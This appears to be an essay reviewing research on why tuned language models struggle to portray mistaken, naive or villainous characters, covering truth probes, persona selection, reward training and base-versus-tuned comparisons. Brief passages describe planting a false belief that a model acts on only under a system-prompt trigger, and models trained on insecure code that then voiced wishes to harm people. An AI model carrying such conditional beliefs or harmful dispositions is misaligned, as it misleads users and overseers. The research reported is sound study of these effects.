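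In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that simulated people tended to settle on the scientific consensus, which made them a poor model of people who resist it on subjects like climate change. Their opinions diverged only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias. These debates are weak evidence of how a model plays a single character in a scene. According to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), most of the evidence that a prompt controls a simulated person's behavior is still qualitative.

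The historical characters make it easier to separate the two explanations because they were also challenged on true claims. The fine-tuned characters on Llama defended 64.9 percent of the true claims that their era accepted, 14.2 percent of the false claims it accepted, and only 0.5 percent of falsehoods that the character would have rejected. Politeness alone doesn't explain these results, because it would make Darwin abandon natural selection as readily as the aether. The characters were slightly more likely to defend a falsehood if it fit their outlook, but whether a claim was true made a much larger difference.

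Politeness can't explain a gap of about 51 percentage points. It probably explains some of the remaining losses, since the characters failed to defend about a third of the true claims against an objection with no argument.

A real person might also waver if told that experts disagreed, so a faithful character needn't score 100 percent. The real Darwin couldn't have known which of his beliefs would turn out to be false, so he should have wavered about equally on the true and false ones. That makes 64.9 percent a more sensible target. By this standard, the characters who went through Open Character Training were about as stubborn as they should be, at 62.3 percent.

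The comparison is rough because the researchers matched the characters' false beliefs by topic to other falsehoods, not to the true claims. Darwin, for example, was probably surer of natural selection than of anything in physics. Telling a character that many experts disagree also suits the present better than the past. Physicists generally accepted the aether in 1882, so a Victorian might well have asked who those experts were.

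### What the model registers as true

If truth affects which claims survive, some trace of it should be detectable inside the model while it plays the part. As a model reads a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded these for 800 true and 800 false statements and fitted a truth probe, a simple classifier that gives each statement a score

s = w · h + b,

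where h is the list of activations at the end of the statement, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score high and false ones low. To compare models, the researchers then rescaled the scores:

z = (s − μ_F) / (μ_T − μ_F).

Here μ_F and μ_T are the average scores of false and true statements, so a typical falsehood has a z of 0 and a typical truth has a z of 1.

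In the fine-tuned Llama characters, false beliefs averaged 0.43 and true beliefs 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the average for false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training raised it by 0.12, which is still small compared with the jump in the defend rate. A character can therefore become much more likely to defend a false belief without the model's activations representing that belief as an ordinary fact.

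The truth probe is an imperfect measure of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to how likely or coherent a statement sounds, and outdated science often sounds plausible. They also trained a separate probe to tell the falsehoods a character would accept from the ones the character would reject. It was right 95.2 percent of the time, and its direction was almost at a right angle to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The model's activations therefore contain plenty of information about what Darwin would have said, separate from information about what is true, so ignorance of history is unlikely to explain the retractions.

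Historical characters should also reject some modern truths, as a Victorian geologist would reject continental drift. Persona prompts and ordinary fine-tuning didn't lower the probe scores of such truths relative to truths the character would accept, though Open Character Training did on Llama. The researchers suggest that it may be easier for a model to recall what a person believed than to exclude everything that person would have denied. This finding concerns only activations, since the challenge test didn't require the characters to deny a modern truth.

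*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that existing measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing a character who believes it. This is a problem for safety researchers, but a novelist can ignore the distinction as long as the model stays in character when another character pushes back.

For fiction, the best training method would confine the false belief to the role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim, and that the claim is false. The model then acted on the claim only when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen3. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs. The character in this experiment was the model's own assistant identity, and the method was not tested on characters such as a flat-earther or a Victorian doctor.

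### Arguing the other side and dropping the role

Conspiracy theories are a harder case than the aether because developers have reasons to discourage them, but tuned models can still argue for them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed a model to talk people into a conspiracy theory, and it often succeeded, so a lack of arguments doesn't explain why a model would write a feeble conspiracy theorist.

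The researchers then told the model to use only accurate information. In 14.8 percent of these conversations, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy at all. The researchers read 60 of the failures and found that the model had often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the conspiracy fell by an average of 14.4 points among people who had these conversations. When assigned to argue against a conspiracy, the model complied 99.5 percent of the time.

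The model was trying to persuade real people, so applying this result to fiction is an inference. But a writer could easily create the same conflict by asking for a man who thinks the moon landings were faked and then, for period detail, telling the model to be historically accurate. The model was still somewhat convincing under the accuracy rule because, in the successful conversations, it used true information in misleading ways. Real conspiracy theorists often do the same, so a fictional one may need very few invented facts to be believable.

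Sometimes the model abandons the character altogether. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to make GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, from the Harry Potter books, and all four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given biographical examples in its prompt replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." The version with a short persona prompt stayed in role and gave advice. A harmful question caused this break, and a harmless misconception might not, but the result shows that asking a model for its character's name is a poor test of whether it will stay in role.

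The choice of model also matters. With the same kind of persona prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.43 for identifying itself as Voldemort, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Haiku rarely refused the identity questions, but it kept answering them as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training is the cause, although they didn't test this.

In another reported failure, a fine-tuned model playing Voldemort solved a problem in the programming language Python, then insisted that he must have mastered it on his travels. The model stayed in character, but it gave Voldemort knowledge he shouldn't have and made up a past to explain it.

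Knowledge from later in the story can remove a character's false belief, because many characters are wrong only about what they haven't found out yet. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured this early knowledge in fiction. In one example, Harry Potter talks in his first year at school about a charm that he learns later. When GPT-3.5 played characters from films and plays, every 100 replies contained 26.5 facts from the character's future in interviews about a scene, and 57.2 when it continued the script's dialogue. GPT-3.5 is old, and newer models may do better.

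Sadeq and colleagues reduced these figures to 14.7 and 38.5 with a procedure that splits each reply into separate facts and removes any that it can't support. The procedure could also remove a character's false beliefs, because part of the check tests whether the storyline supports a statement, not whether the character believes it at that moment. For example, if a young hero wrongly suspects a teacher of theft, the procedure might delete the suspicion as an error.

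None of these studies measured how often a narrator steps in to correct a character, so it is unknown how often tuned models do this in an ordinary story about a mistaken adult. The closest examples are the bracketed notes that models playing young children wrote when given the expert prompt.

Some researchers instruct a character not to change his mind. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates an online discussion in which one participant's prompt states that he believes a false claim and adds, "If others disagree or present counter-arguments, do not change your view." This gives the experiment the steady source of falsehood it needs. In a novel, the same instruction would produce a character whom no evidence could persuade, which would suit a fanatic but not most people who are mistaken.

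### Villains as a comparison

Tuned models also have trouble with wicked characters, and this may have something in common with their trouble with mistaken ones. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told leading tuned models to act as an expert actor and continue a scene in the character's persona. Another model listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

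S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T,

where D is the total of these penalties, D_m is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of turns the character speaks, which compensates for the greater chance of a slip in a longer scene.

Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Maeve, a cunning queen, tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match in which Maeve gave away valuable information and Erawan revealed family secrets. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a wary battle of wits with fewer lapses.

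This is direct evidence about vice in fiction, and it might extend to error, since developers train assistants to be honest and accurate as well as kind, and deceitful villains drew some of the highest penalties. However, a model could be good at playing liars and bad at playing mistaken characters, or the reverse, because Maeve has to hide a truth she knows, while Darwin has to believe the false things he says.

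The scores also give little reason to expect models to struggle to play ordinary mistaken people. Most such people would belong among the flawed but good characters, who scored almost as well as the paragons. This doesn't prove that the models kept these characters' mistakes. The judge scored consistency with traits such as bravery and impulsiveness, so a character who should have been wrong could give the right answer without losing points, as long as he stayed true to his traits.

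Paranoia is the trait closest to a false belief, and the results for it are mixed. Paranoid villains had an average penalty of 3.47, among the highest for any villainous trait. But the five villains with the lowest penalties also included paranoid characters, such as Old Whateley from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, at 1.11. Paragons described as loyal had a higher average penalty (3.43) than villains described as cruel (3.33), so whether a trait is good or bad can't be the only thing that makes it hard to play.

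Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but this is conjecture because they tested no base models. Even if they are right, safety training wouldn't explain Darwin's retreat, because a belief in the aether harms nobody. Holocaust denial is both false and hateful, so if a model softens a character who holds that belief, readers can't tell from the scene alone whether the falsehood or the hatred caused the change.

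## Why tuning pulls characters toward correct answers

Post-training could make Raphael's answers more accurate in two ways. The tuned model might write a different pupil, one who knows how to borrow, or it might write Raphael but correct his arithmetic. *R²A* (2026), a proposal for matching a model's persona to its task, calls the choice of character "persona selection" and the way the model plays it "persona realization". A fuller description of Raphael should help if the model is choosing the wrong pupil, but it may not stop the model from correcting Raphael's arithmetic.

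### A mixture of speakers

A base model has to infer from the text who is speaking. Kang and colleagues describe its next utterance as a mixture over possible speakers. For a limited set of speakers, the formula is

p(u|c) = Σ_z p(u|c, z) p(z|c),

where c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is a possible speaker, including that person's beliefs, goals and mood. The weight p(z|c) is the probability that this speaker is the one talking, and p(u|c, z) is the probability that such a speaker would say u. The formula describes the model's output and doesn't imply that the model keeps a list of speakers.

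Suppose a text opens with a third-grader starting a subtraction problem and doesn't show how good he is. The base model assigns a 60 percent probability to a weak pupil, who gets 70 percent of such problems wrong, and 40 percent to a strong one, who gets 10 percent wrong. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46 percent. If post-training shifts the probabilities to 10 and 90 percent, the error rate falls to 16 percent because the weak pupil appears less often, not because either pupil has improved.

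The mixture also explains how a character can be consistently mistaken. After one error, the weak pupil is 91 percent likely under the base model's weights, and the chance of another error rises from 46 to 65 percent. Under the tuned model's weights, that chance rises from 16 to only 36 percent, because the good pupil is still more likely after one error.

A short description such as "a boy who is bad at math" fits many boys, so two runs of the same prompt may produce pupils with different weaknesses. Kang and colleagues don't count this as a fault in the model, since the prompt never specified which boy. If a writer likes a new trait that appears in one run, such as a habit of skipping zeros, they have to add it to the prompt for later runs to keep it.

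Kang and colleagues also argue that, after instruction tuning, the speaker's personality becomes largely independent of the context. This is probably too strong as a general rule. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a weak math pupil, it did 25 percentage points worse than it did without a character, so the description had some effect.

### Rewarding correct answers

Preference training could also act on the answers themselves, whoever is speaking. In a common form of it, the developer rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. The training maximizes

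E[r(y)] − b · KL(q‖p),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, E is the average over the answers the model gives, p is the starting model's distribution, and q is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and b sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is

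p′(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. The quantity that training maximizes can be rewritten as b log Z − b · KL(q‖p′). Only the last part depends on q, and it disappears when q equals p′.

Suppose the pupil starts with an error rate of 46 percent, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and b is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by e², about 7.39, so it rises from 0.54 to 3.99, while the weight of wrong answers stays at 0.46. The error rate falls to 0.46 / 4.45, or about 10 percent. With b at 0.25, it would fall to about 1.5 percent.

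Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) say in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that developers often omit the penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers. A character's mistakes on such problems would then tend toward zero. The weak pupil played by o1 got 99 percent of his math problems right, which would fit this explanation, but one model's score can't establish the cause.

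The reward formula also changes the mix of speakers. In the invented example, the weak pupil's weight falls from 60 to 39 percent because he earns less reward. His error rate falls too, from 70 to 24 percent, and the better pupil's falls from 10 to 1.5 percent.

### When the prompt leaves no doubt about the character

The accounts' predictions differ once the prompt describes a character so fully that no other speaker is plausible. The table continues the invented example with b at 0.5, and each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers.

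| Character | Base model | Tuning shifts only the speaker weights | Tuning rewards correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil of unknown ability | 46 | 16 | 10 |
| Fully described pupil who errs 70% of the time | 70 | 70 | 24 |
| Fully described pupil who errs 99% of the time | 99 | 99 | 93 |

If tuning shifts only the weights on the two pupils, a good enough description reverses the shift. Suppose the weak pupil starts with a weight of 10 percent and the good one with 90. A description that fits the weak pupil a thousand times better would make him 99 percent likely. If tuning rewards correct answers, a description can't fully restore the errors of a pupil who is often wrong, but it can nearly restore those of one who is always wrong. A writer would therefore do better to give Raphael a rule that always produces the mistake than to say that he often makes it.

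The reward may also depend on the request. If the people comparing answers saw a prompt asking for a weak pupil and preferred a convincing mistake, training would reward the wrong answer, and the error rate in the example would rise from 46 to 86 percent. If the reward account is right, tuned models should have trouble portraying mistaken characters only where training favored accuracy regardless of the role.

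The simulated Darwin is a useful test because his prompt made clear who was speaking. A reward for truth would make him give up the aether more readily than natural selection, but a shift in speaker weights would not. The fine-tuned historical characters did retract false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed how the model's activations represented the truth. This favors the reward account, but it isn't decisive because there was no base model for comparison.

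### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, is the most developed version of the idea that tuning chooses a speaker. Under this account, post-training selects and refines a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. To predict the effect of training a model to give a certain answer, they ask what sort of character would give it. Thousands of accurate answers would point to a knowledgeable and careful character, who would be poorly suited to playing Raphael.

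Some evidence for this comes from models trained to write insecure computer code, which then said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. The broader change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. By the same reasoning, a developer could reward a model for playing mistaken characters on request without making the Assistant less accurate, but these experiments didn't test that.

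When a tuned model plays Raphael, it might have switched from the Assistant to Raphael, or it might be producing the Assistant's impression of Raphael. Marks and colleagues discuss how one persona might play another, and note that an unfaithful actor could distort the part. An Assistant playing a child would already know the correct answer and might reveal it.

They also consider a stricter theory, in which training only changes how probable each speaker is, as new evidence would. They think this is too strong, partly because of an experiment in which a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide its task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions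 of the test, the tuned model favored the task that the Assistant preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

The model was continuing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. If a preference for accuracy spreads in the same way, moving Raphael's lines out of the assistant's turn may not restore his mistakes. But the coin toss measured a preference between tasks, one of which was monstrous, and writing a wrong subtraction is much milder.

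### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, using five prompts per role and the same 240 questions, and discarded responses that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations for each role and for the model answering as itself. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of the roles to the average for the model as itself.

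This direction was close to the one along which the roles varied most. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, near the default Assistant, and characters such as ghosts and bards were at the other. "Fool" was among the five roles least like the default Assistant in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen.

Distance along the assistant axis is a doubtful measure of how incompetent a character is, so it may not explain why incompetent characters are hard to play. Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether any character's answers were correct. A "fool" can also be a witty court jester. "Amateur" is a closer match for incompetence, but in all three models it stood out on the second-largest direction of variation, not the largest.

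The axis affects whether a model takes on a role. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked for its name, it replied that it was Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience, who is a more complete character than Qwen but still an expert. Pushing further produced someone who prayed to "the god of the code."

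Base models have a similar axis. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on text written by the tuned version, and the main directions of variation in its activations were nearly identical to the tuned version's. They also took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while those models completed openings such as "My job is to." The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training builds the Assistant from helpful human characters the base model can already portray. It doesn't show that a base model is helpful by default, since the researchers had to push it in that direction.

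*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found similar continuity in Olmo 3. The direction for evil formed within about the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although the one for humor had barely emerged by the end. Directions taken from early in pretraining could still change the finished tuned model's behavior. Instruction tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness direction. The directions for evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) lost strength mainly during preference training. The four traits studied did not include ignorance or error, so it's only a guess that preference training would suppress a mistaken character too.

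### The Assistant inside a role

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether the Assistant remains present behind a character. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler components called features, on the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a short story.

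Features linked to the Assistant stayed active when the model role-played any of the four characters. One feature, which makes the model reassure the user, was active in at least 99.5 percent of responses, including the dog's. In stories, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, except for one in an early layer. The researchers confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

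This is only weak support for asking for a story about Raphael instead of telling the model to be Raphael. Part of the difference may be because the conversations contained an emotional user to reassure and the story requests didn't. The researchers also didn't check whether the characters made mistakes. GPT-4 wrote Alice's perfect long division in a story, so the story form doesn't guarantee a faithful portrayal.

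### Less randomness as a simpler explanation

Tuned models also vary less from one answer to the next, and this alone could remove some mistakes. Researchers call the process sharpening. It raises each answer's probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescales:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α.

Sharpening makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a base model playing Raphael gives the wrong answer, 351, in 70 percent of its attempts and the right answer, 251, in the rest. With α at 2, his error rate rises to 84 percent. But if a character is guessing, with a 30 percent chance of the right answer and a 10 percent chance of each of seven wrong ones, the same sharpening cuts the error rate from 70 to 44 percent, because no single wrong answer is as likely as the right one.

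Sharpening could therefore explain why simulated people like Ms. Huang all give the correct melting point of aluminum, if the base model's wrong guesses were spread over many different values. But it can't explain why a tuned model would correct Raphael's mistake if that mistake was the base model's most likely answer.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could give a matched base and tuned model the same text, chosen so that the base model's most common answer is a mistake. If tuning sharpens the base model's probabilities, the tuned model should make that mistake even more often. If tuning rewards correct answers, the tuned model should make it less often, and its most common answer may change. The answer should be a single token, such as the digit Raphael writes in the tens column, because, as Mittal and colleagues note, reducing randomness one token at a time isn't the same as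 sharpening the probabilities of whole responses.

There is good evidence of sharpening outside fiction. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 matched pairs of base and tuned models on multi-step tasks that involved using software tools. Each model tried every task up to 128 times. On a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6 percent of tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 30 percent for the tuned version. The share of tasks it always solved rose from zero to 26 percent after tuning, but the share it never solved also rose, from 12.4 to 44 percent.

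If tuning had only made successful answers more likely, fewer tasks should have failed every time. The comparison isn't perfect, because the base models had extra instructions and more forgiving software. Still, it shows that a tuned model can be more consistently wrong than its base model. That consistency would help in portraying Raphael if the tuned model kept his particular mistake.

Other evidence suggests that sharpening isn't the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were also less accurate at predicting people's choices, which shouldn't happen if tuning left the most likely answer unchanged. Mittal and colleagues trained already-tuned models on math problems, comparing sharpening with rewards for correct answers. Qwen2.5 3B scored 66.9 percent on one test after training with rewards. With sharpening, it scored 63.5 percent when they stopped training early,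 but only 19.6 percent by the end, because sharpening favored responses that were too short.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sharpened a base model without training it, by changing how the model draws its answers, and reports reasoning scores on a par with those from reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) instead trained base models to match the sharpened distribution closely, and found that the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Turning down a base model's randomness could still make a guessing character more accurate without any post-training, so writers should be careful about doing it.

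### Whether better base models make fewer mistakes

A base model may also get better at facts and arithmetic as developers improve it, and its characters might then make fewer mistakes. Marks and colleagues discuss a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The character's writer may have intended the mistake or may believe the claim too. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of its own, but it should get better at writing a character's mistakes, because pretraining teaches it to predict what people write, including their errors.

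Older base models probably made many mistakes out of ignorance, and davinci's answer of 100 when converting 100°C to Fahrenheit may have been one of them. A newer base model that answers 212 hasn't necessarily become worse at portraying people. If the text shows that the speaker confuses the two scales, the newer model should be more likely to continue the confusion.

Comparing matched pairs separates this kind of progress from the effects of tuning, but the Assistant may influence even a recent base model. Marks and colleagues note that pretraining text now includes information about earlier chatbots, so a base model may have learned to portray an assistant before any tuning.

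## Choosing between a base model and its tuned version

A researcher could test whether a base model or its tuned version is better at portraying mistaken characters by having each write the same scene a few hundred times, then counting the mistakes that the character makes and doesn't correct. A brief search found no study that does this. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how well each version predicts real people. Base models usually do better in these experiments, but often by a small margin, and tuned models do better on some kinds of question.

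Some studies compare fiction by base and tuned models, but they don't look at whether the characters are right or wrong. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examines 1,389 very short stories that seven base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models wrote from ten prompts, and finds that post-training made the writing more predictable. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and reports that tuning changed the style of fiction, including mysteries and romances, much more than the style of news and academic writing. These findings are reasons to prefer a base model's prose, but a less predictable story doesn't necessarily have characters who make mistakes.

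*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Pageshift Entertainment trained specifically to write fiction, using about 6,000 public-domain books. The paper argues that fiction often depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narration, which assistant training teaches models to avoid. An unreliable narrator may be mistaken rather than dishonest, so the argument could also apply to characters who get things wrong. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in an evaluation of writing quality, but a quality score doesn't show whether its characters make convincing mistakes.

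### Predicting people's answers

The largest comparison of base and tuned models uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one example, the person sees strings of letters and presses E for a real English word or R for anything else. They correctly accept "bloodshed" and reject "bunkpunk," but they also reject the real word "seaplane," and a model scores well on that response only if it assigns a high probability to the mistake.

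Binz and colleagues scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the same penalty developers use in pretraining. The penalty is 2.3 if a model gives the mistaken R a probability of 10 percent, and 0.9 if it gives it 40 percent. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest average penalty, 1.557, which is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21 percent. That is better than it sounds, because some of the experiments allow a great many responses.

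To compare matched pairs, the researchers calculated a measure called Cohen's d for each experiment and averaged the results:

d = (M_T − M_B) / s,

where M_T and M_B are the average penalties of the tuned and base models, and s is the standard deviation of the penalties. A positive d means that the tuned model predicts people less well. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

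These effects are small, since a d of 0.11 is about half the 0.2 that conventionally counts as small. If the two models' penalties followed bell curves of equal width, a random penalty from the tuned model would be larger than one from the base model about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if tuning made no difference. The effect is consistent, though, with the base model beating its tuned version in almost every direct comparison. The difference would be hard to notice in a single scene, but it could matter in a game with thousands of lines of dialogue.

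The losses were largest in psycholinguistics, which covers how people handle words and sentences, and in reasoning, which includes logic problems and spotting fraudulent emails. The reasoning result is more relevant to a character like the sheriff who arrests the wrong man, but it is still indirect evidence.

The gap between base and tuned models has also grown. For instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so a newer tuned model isn't necessarily worse than an older one, but a writer loses more by choosing it over its base version.

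Sharpening could lower tuned models' scores simply because people are erratic. Binz and colleagues tested this explanation on experiments with a fixed set of options by counting how often the model's most likely option matched the participant's choice. Sharpening alone would not have changed this count, but the tuned models did worse, so it can't be the only cause. A writer therefore can't fully undo the effect of tuning by raising a model's randomness setting, which evens out the probabilities but leaves the same option most likely.

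The chat template doesn't explain the gap either. The main results come from plain text prompts for both kinds of model, because the tuned models did even worse in their own templates, especially the Qwen3 models.

Adding a short interview before each transcript barely helped either kind of model. The interview gave facts such as the person's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. Its effect ranged from a d of −0.02, a slight loss, to 0.02, a slight gain, and was no larger in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

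That result is less damaging to persona prompts than it looks, because a transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which probably reveal more about them than their age does. The interview also didn't cover what the person got wrong, whereas Raphael's profile describes exactly how he subtracts. For fiction, a character's biography is probably a poor substitute for a description of the character's mistakes, or for some earlier lines in which the character makes them.

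Further training doesn't have to make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of psychology experiments. It predicted people better on tasks not in its training data, by an average d of 0.28. Writers who can train their own model are probably better off starting from a base model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained to write the human side of a conversation with an assistant. Those that started from base models sounded more like real people and were better at ending a conversation than those that started from tuned models. The two groups were about equally good at sticking to a role.

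### Decisions that depend on what came before

Base models have a much clearer advantage when people are reacting to what someone has done to them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 matched pairs on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decides whether to pay. This happens 20 times, so a buyer who has been cheated may turn down a good product later.

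In the other games, players divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, or repeatedly chose between two options whose payoffs depended on the other player's choice. Their opponents were language models or strategies derived from one, though the players didn't know this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. The version with the higher correlation won the comparison. The last two rows of the table are for single decisions with no earlier rounds.

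| Type of decision | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-option games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Two-option games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base models predicted people's decisions better than their tuned versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons. There were originally 480 comparisons (120 pairs in four kinds of game), but the researchers excluded pairs that gave too little probability to the words for the decisions, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. With nothing excluded, base models did better in 380 of the 480.

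Some of the differences were large, which a count of wins doesn't show. In the bargaining game, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B correlated with people's decisions at 0.39, while the tuned version correlated at −0.27. The tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The base model was far from accurate, but it made this error less often.

In these comparisons, each model received the game in its usual format, plain text for base models and a chat template for tuned ones. Shapira and colleagues repeated the test with matching formats. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both versions got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template, which the base models had never trained on. Format therefore can't explain why base models win, though it may add to their lead, since the ratio was 9.7 to 1 when the formats differed.

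Telling the models that the player was inexperienced made almost no difference. In the bargaining and price games, base models won by 104 to 5 with a "naive" persona prompt, which said the player had no prior experience, and by 101 to 5 with each of the standard and expert prompts. So a brief statement that a character is a beginner probably won't make up for tuning. This is a weak test of incompetence, though, because the prompt didn't say what a beginner would get wrong.

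Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models when there were no earlier rounds. This held in all 12 types of two-option game that the researchers tested as single decisions, and in choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4.

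Shapira and colleagues suggest that people's one-off decisions are closer to what a textbook recommends. In the games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Tuned models' predictions were closer to this solution than base models' (0.41 compared with 0.28). Players with a history also retaliate and hold grudges, which a textbook solution for a single game leaves out.

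Indirect evidence favors a base model for fictional characters whose bad decisions result from earlier events in the plot, such as a merchant who has been cheated twice and now refuses an honest offer. This evidence concerns poor judgment rather than false beliefs. It also suggests that a writer shouldn't choose between the base and tuned models after only the character's first line, where the tuned model is most likely to look better.

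### Shared mistakes and scattered ones

Some mistakes are common to most people, while others differ from person to person. This may affect which model is better at them. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict the way a group's answers would divide among the options in a survey or experiment. They used 20 sets of data, covering subjects such as political opinions, moral dilemmas and general knowledge. The score is essentially

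S = 100 × (1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)),

where P is how people's answers were divided, Q is the model's prediction, and U is an equal split among the options. D is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an equal split scores 0.

In 13 matched pairs, the effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement with normalized entropy,

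H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k,

where k is the number of options and p_i is the proportion of people who chose option i. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the options are equally popular. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at an H of about 0.8. Above that, the base models were better. On a yes-or-no question, an H of 0.8 means that people split about 76 to 24.

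Suppose that on an invented question with four options, 70 percent of people share a misconception and choose the same wrong answer, 20 percent choose the right one, and 5 percent choose each of the others. H is 0.63, so the tuned model should predict people better. On a second invented question, also with four options, people are guessing, and 30 percent choose the right answer while 25, 25 and 20 percent choose the wrong ones. H is 0.99, which favors the base model. By this reasoning, a tuned model would suit a character with a popular misconception, and a base model would suit one whose mistakes could be almost anything.

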